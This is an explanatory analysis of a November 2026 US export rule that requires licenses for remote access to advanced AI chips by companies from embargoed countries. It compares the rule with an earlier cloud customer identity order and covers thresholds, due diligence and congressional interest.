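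The bureau went further on 16 November 2026, when it filed an interim final rule that took effect three days later. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. (Another of Trump's executive orders made "super intelligence" the administration's official term for AI.) The rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions on chips.

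### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) put the licensing duty on whoever exports a chip, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country, rather than simply declaring that renting a chip is an export. That person needs a license if they know the chip is going to a data center that will give a significant amount of computing power to certain companies.

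Each of the companies in question, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the affected data centers as located in those countries, but the rule covers data centers "wherever located" that serve companies from them.

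The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A leading AI chip of 2023 could do about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. About 750 of these chips would reach the threshold, as would a smaller number of newer chips.

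This threshold is far below the interim test in Biden's AI order, which required a cluster of about 100,000 such chips. A cluster of 750 would need more than four years at full speed to perform the 10^26 calculations in that test. The new threshold also measures the capacity a customer can use rather than the calculations used to train a particular model, so the provider doesn't have to work out whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one.

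Suppose a Chinese AI company's Singapore subsidiary wants to rent 2,000 chips of this kind from a Malaysian data center. Their combined score is 32,000,000, well over the threshold. Because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is Chinese, an exporter who knows about the plan needs a license to send the chips. If the data center instead rents them to a Malaysian reseller that serves the Chinese company, the rule can still apply, because it covers indirect access.

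Splitting the 2,000 chips equally among four data centers would put each one below the threshold, but the rule adds linked sites together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked sites as those networked to share resources and balance workloads as a whole. Four unconnected sites might avoid being counted together, though they would be much less useful for training a single large model.

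The duty continues after the chips arrive. If the Malaysian data center buys chips for local customers and later rents 2,000 of them to the Chinese company, the owner or operator may need a license for the change of use. A data center that was already serving such customers above the threshold when the rule came out must get a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them, or "face future export restrictions".

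The bureau reviews license applications case by case, so approval is possible. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online store. But the rule has no minimum share of American content, according to Morrison Foerster, so a covered American chip remains subject to it even inside a foreign-made server.

Separately, the bureau began requiring licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers chips unusually likely to be diverted. Exporters can supply American companies' operations there without a license if they file reports. The supplier of the Malaysian data center in the example might therefore need a license even if the data center had no Chinese customers.

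The treatment of past business may cause disputes. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about the legality of some earlier data center deals "significant but contestable". A data center that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could reasonably complain if the government now treated its earlier business as unlawful.

### What data centers must learn about customers

Under the rule, data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. A data center must at least identify a customer's ultimate parent and find out where both companies are headquartered. It must also look for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. These checks go beyond the license test. A company in Dubai with a Chinese minority investor would need a closer look, but that investment alone would not mean the company was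 headquartered in China.

The data center's operator also has to know how much capacity each such customer gets, including through linked sites and resellers. If the operator relies on the recommender exemption, it needs to know roughly what the customer uses the chips for.

The records Trump wanted in 2021 were meant to help investigators find a person after an attack. An export official deciding whether to grant a license mainly wants to know which company is behind the customer and what it will do with the chips. A shell company's ownership records could provide much of this information before any chips ship, but they may not identify the employee who logs in.

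### The two rules side by side

| | The 2021 order and the surviving parts of the 2024 proposal | The November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | IEEPA and the emergency over foreign hacking | Export regulations, with the 2018 export control law cited for skipping prior comment |
| Trigger | A foreign customer has or opens an account with a US provider | Advanced chips will give significant computing power to companies from listed countries |
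| Who must check | US cloud providers | Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers |
| Who they identify | Foreign account holders and the owners of foreign companies | Corporate customers, their parents, owners and controllers |
| Purpose | Deter hackers and help investigators trace them | Stop rivals from using restricted chips remotely |
| Consequence for the customer | An account after passing the checks | No access above the threshold without a license |
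| Status in December 2026 | No final identity rule | In force |

The legal basis explains much of the difference in speed. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose the new rule without first asking for comments. That act exempts export rules from the usual notice-and-comment procedure, which Trump had ordered for the identity rule. The bureau is taking comments for 60 days, but companies must comply in the meantime.

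The 2018 law is also permanent, so an export rule, unlike the cloud order, doesn't depend on a president renewing an emergency each spring. Export controls did depend on emergency powers after their earlier law lapsed in 2001. Presidents kept the regulations going under IEEPA until Congress passed the 2018 law.

The two rules also cover largely different machines. A hacker in Moscow who rents a $12 virtual server in Virginia is outside the November export rule, even though Russia is under an arms embargo, because the server probably has no advanced chip and nobody is exporting it. The identity rule would at least require an American provider to check the hacker's name. In the Malaysian example, the export rule would apply because of the chips in the data center, but an identity rule under the 2021 order would not apply if the data center had no American owner and resold no American company's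 servers.

Even a large AI cluster in Virginia appears to fall outside the November export rule if its chips never leave the country. The revoked reporting clause would have covered a Chinese company that trained a large model there, so the export rule does not fully replace that clause.

### A descendant or a parallel?

The evidence suggests that the new license requirement parallels the 2021 order but did not come from it. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentions neither that order nor the emergency over hacking in the rule's summary or opening statement of purpose. It calls the requirement "a logical extension of existing controls", meaning the controls on sending chips to companies from the listed countries. The 132-page document may cite the 2021 order further in, since export regulations often list many legal authorities, including orders issued under several emergencies. Such a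 citation alone would not show that the order shaped the rule.

The new rule also has its own docket and regulatory number, and it amends the export regulations. The Department of Commerce had placed the 2024 proposal in a different part of the federal code, which the new rule does not amend.

The resemblance is still more than superficial. The same bureau issued the 2024 proposal and the November rule, and in both it had to deal with customers hidden behind shell companies and resellers. Under both, being aware of a high probability that something is true can count as knowing it. Here the cloud proposal probably borrowed from the export regulations, which had used that definition of knowledge for many years. The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences, including import restrictions. This resembles the 2021 order's special measures against countries, though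 Commerce would be acting on the movement of chips instead of the behavior of hackers.

The November rule is closer to the part of the 2024 proposal that Biden added. It addresses the concern about rented chips that Egan and Heim raised in 2023, and it goes further than Biden's reporting clause by requiring a license. The bureau lists cyber-espionage among the harms, along with better weapons and disinformation. The rule is meant to limit what a powerful AI model could do for a foreign military or intelligence service, rather than to stop spies from using American IP addresses to log in to US companies' systems.

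### Attention in Congress

Members of Congress have also focused on chips. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as a way of closing "dangerous export control loopholes". He did not mention hackers on rented servers. The Remote Access Security Act, a House bill, has a similar focus, since it would write control over remote access into the 2018 export law.

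It is unclear whether any bill introduced in 2026 would revive identity checks for ordinary cloud customers. Unlike Commerce under the 2021 order, Congress could require checks on American customers as well as foreign ones, so a hacker couldn't avoid them by pretending to live in the United States. Congress could also specify who must verify a foreign reseller's customers, which has been uncertain again since January 2025.
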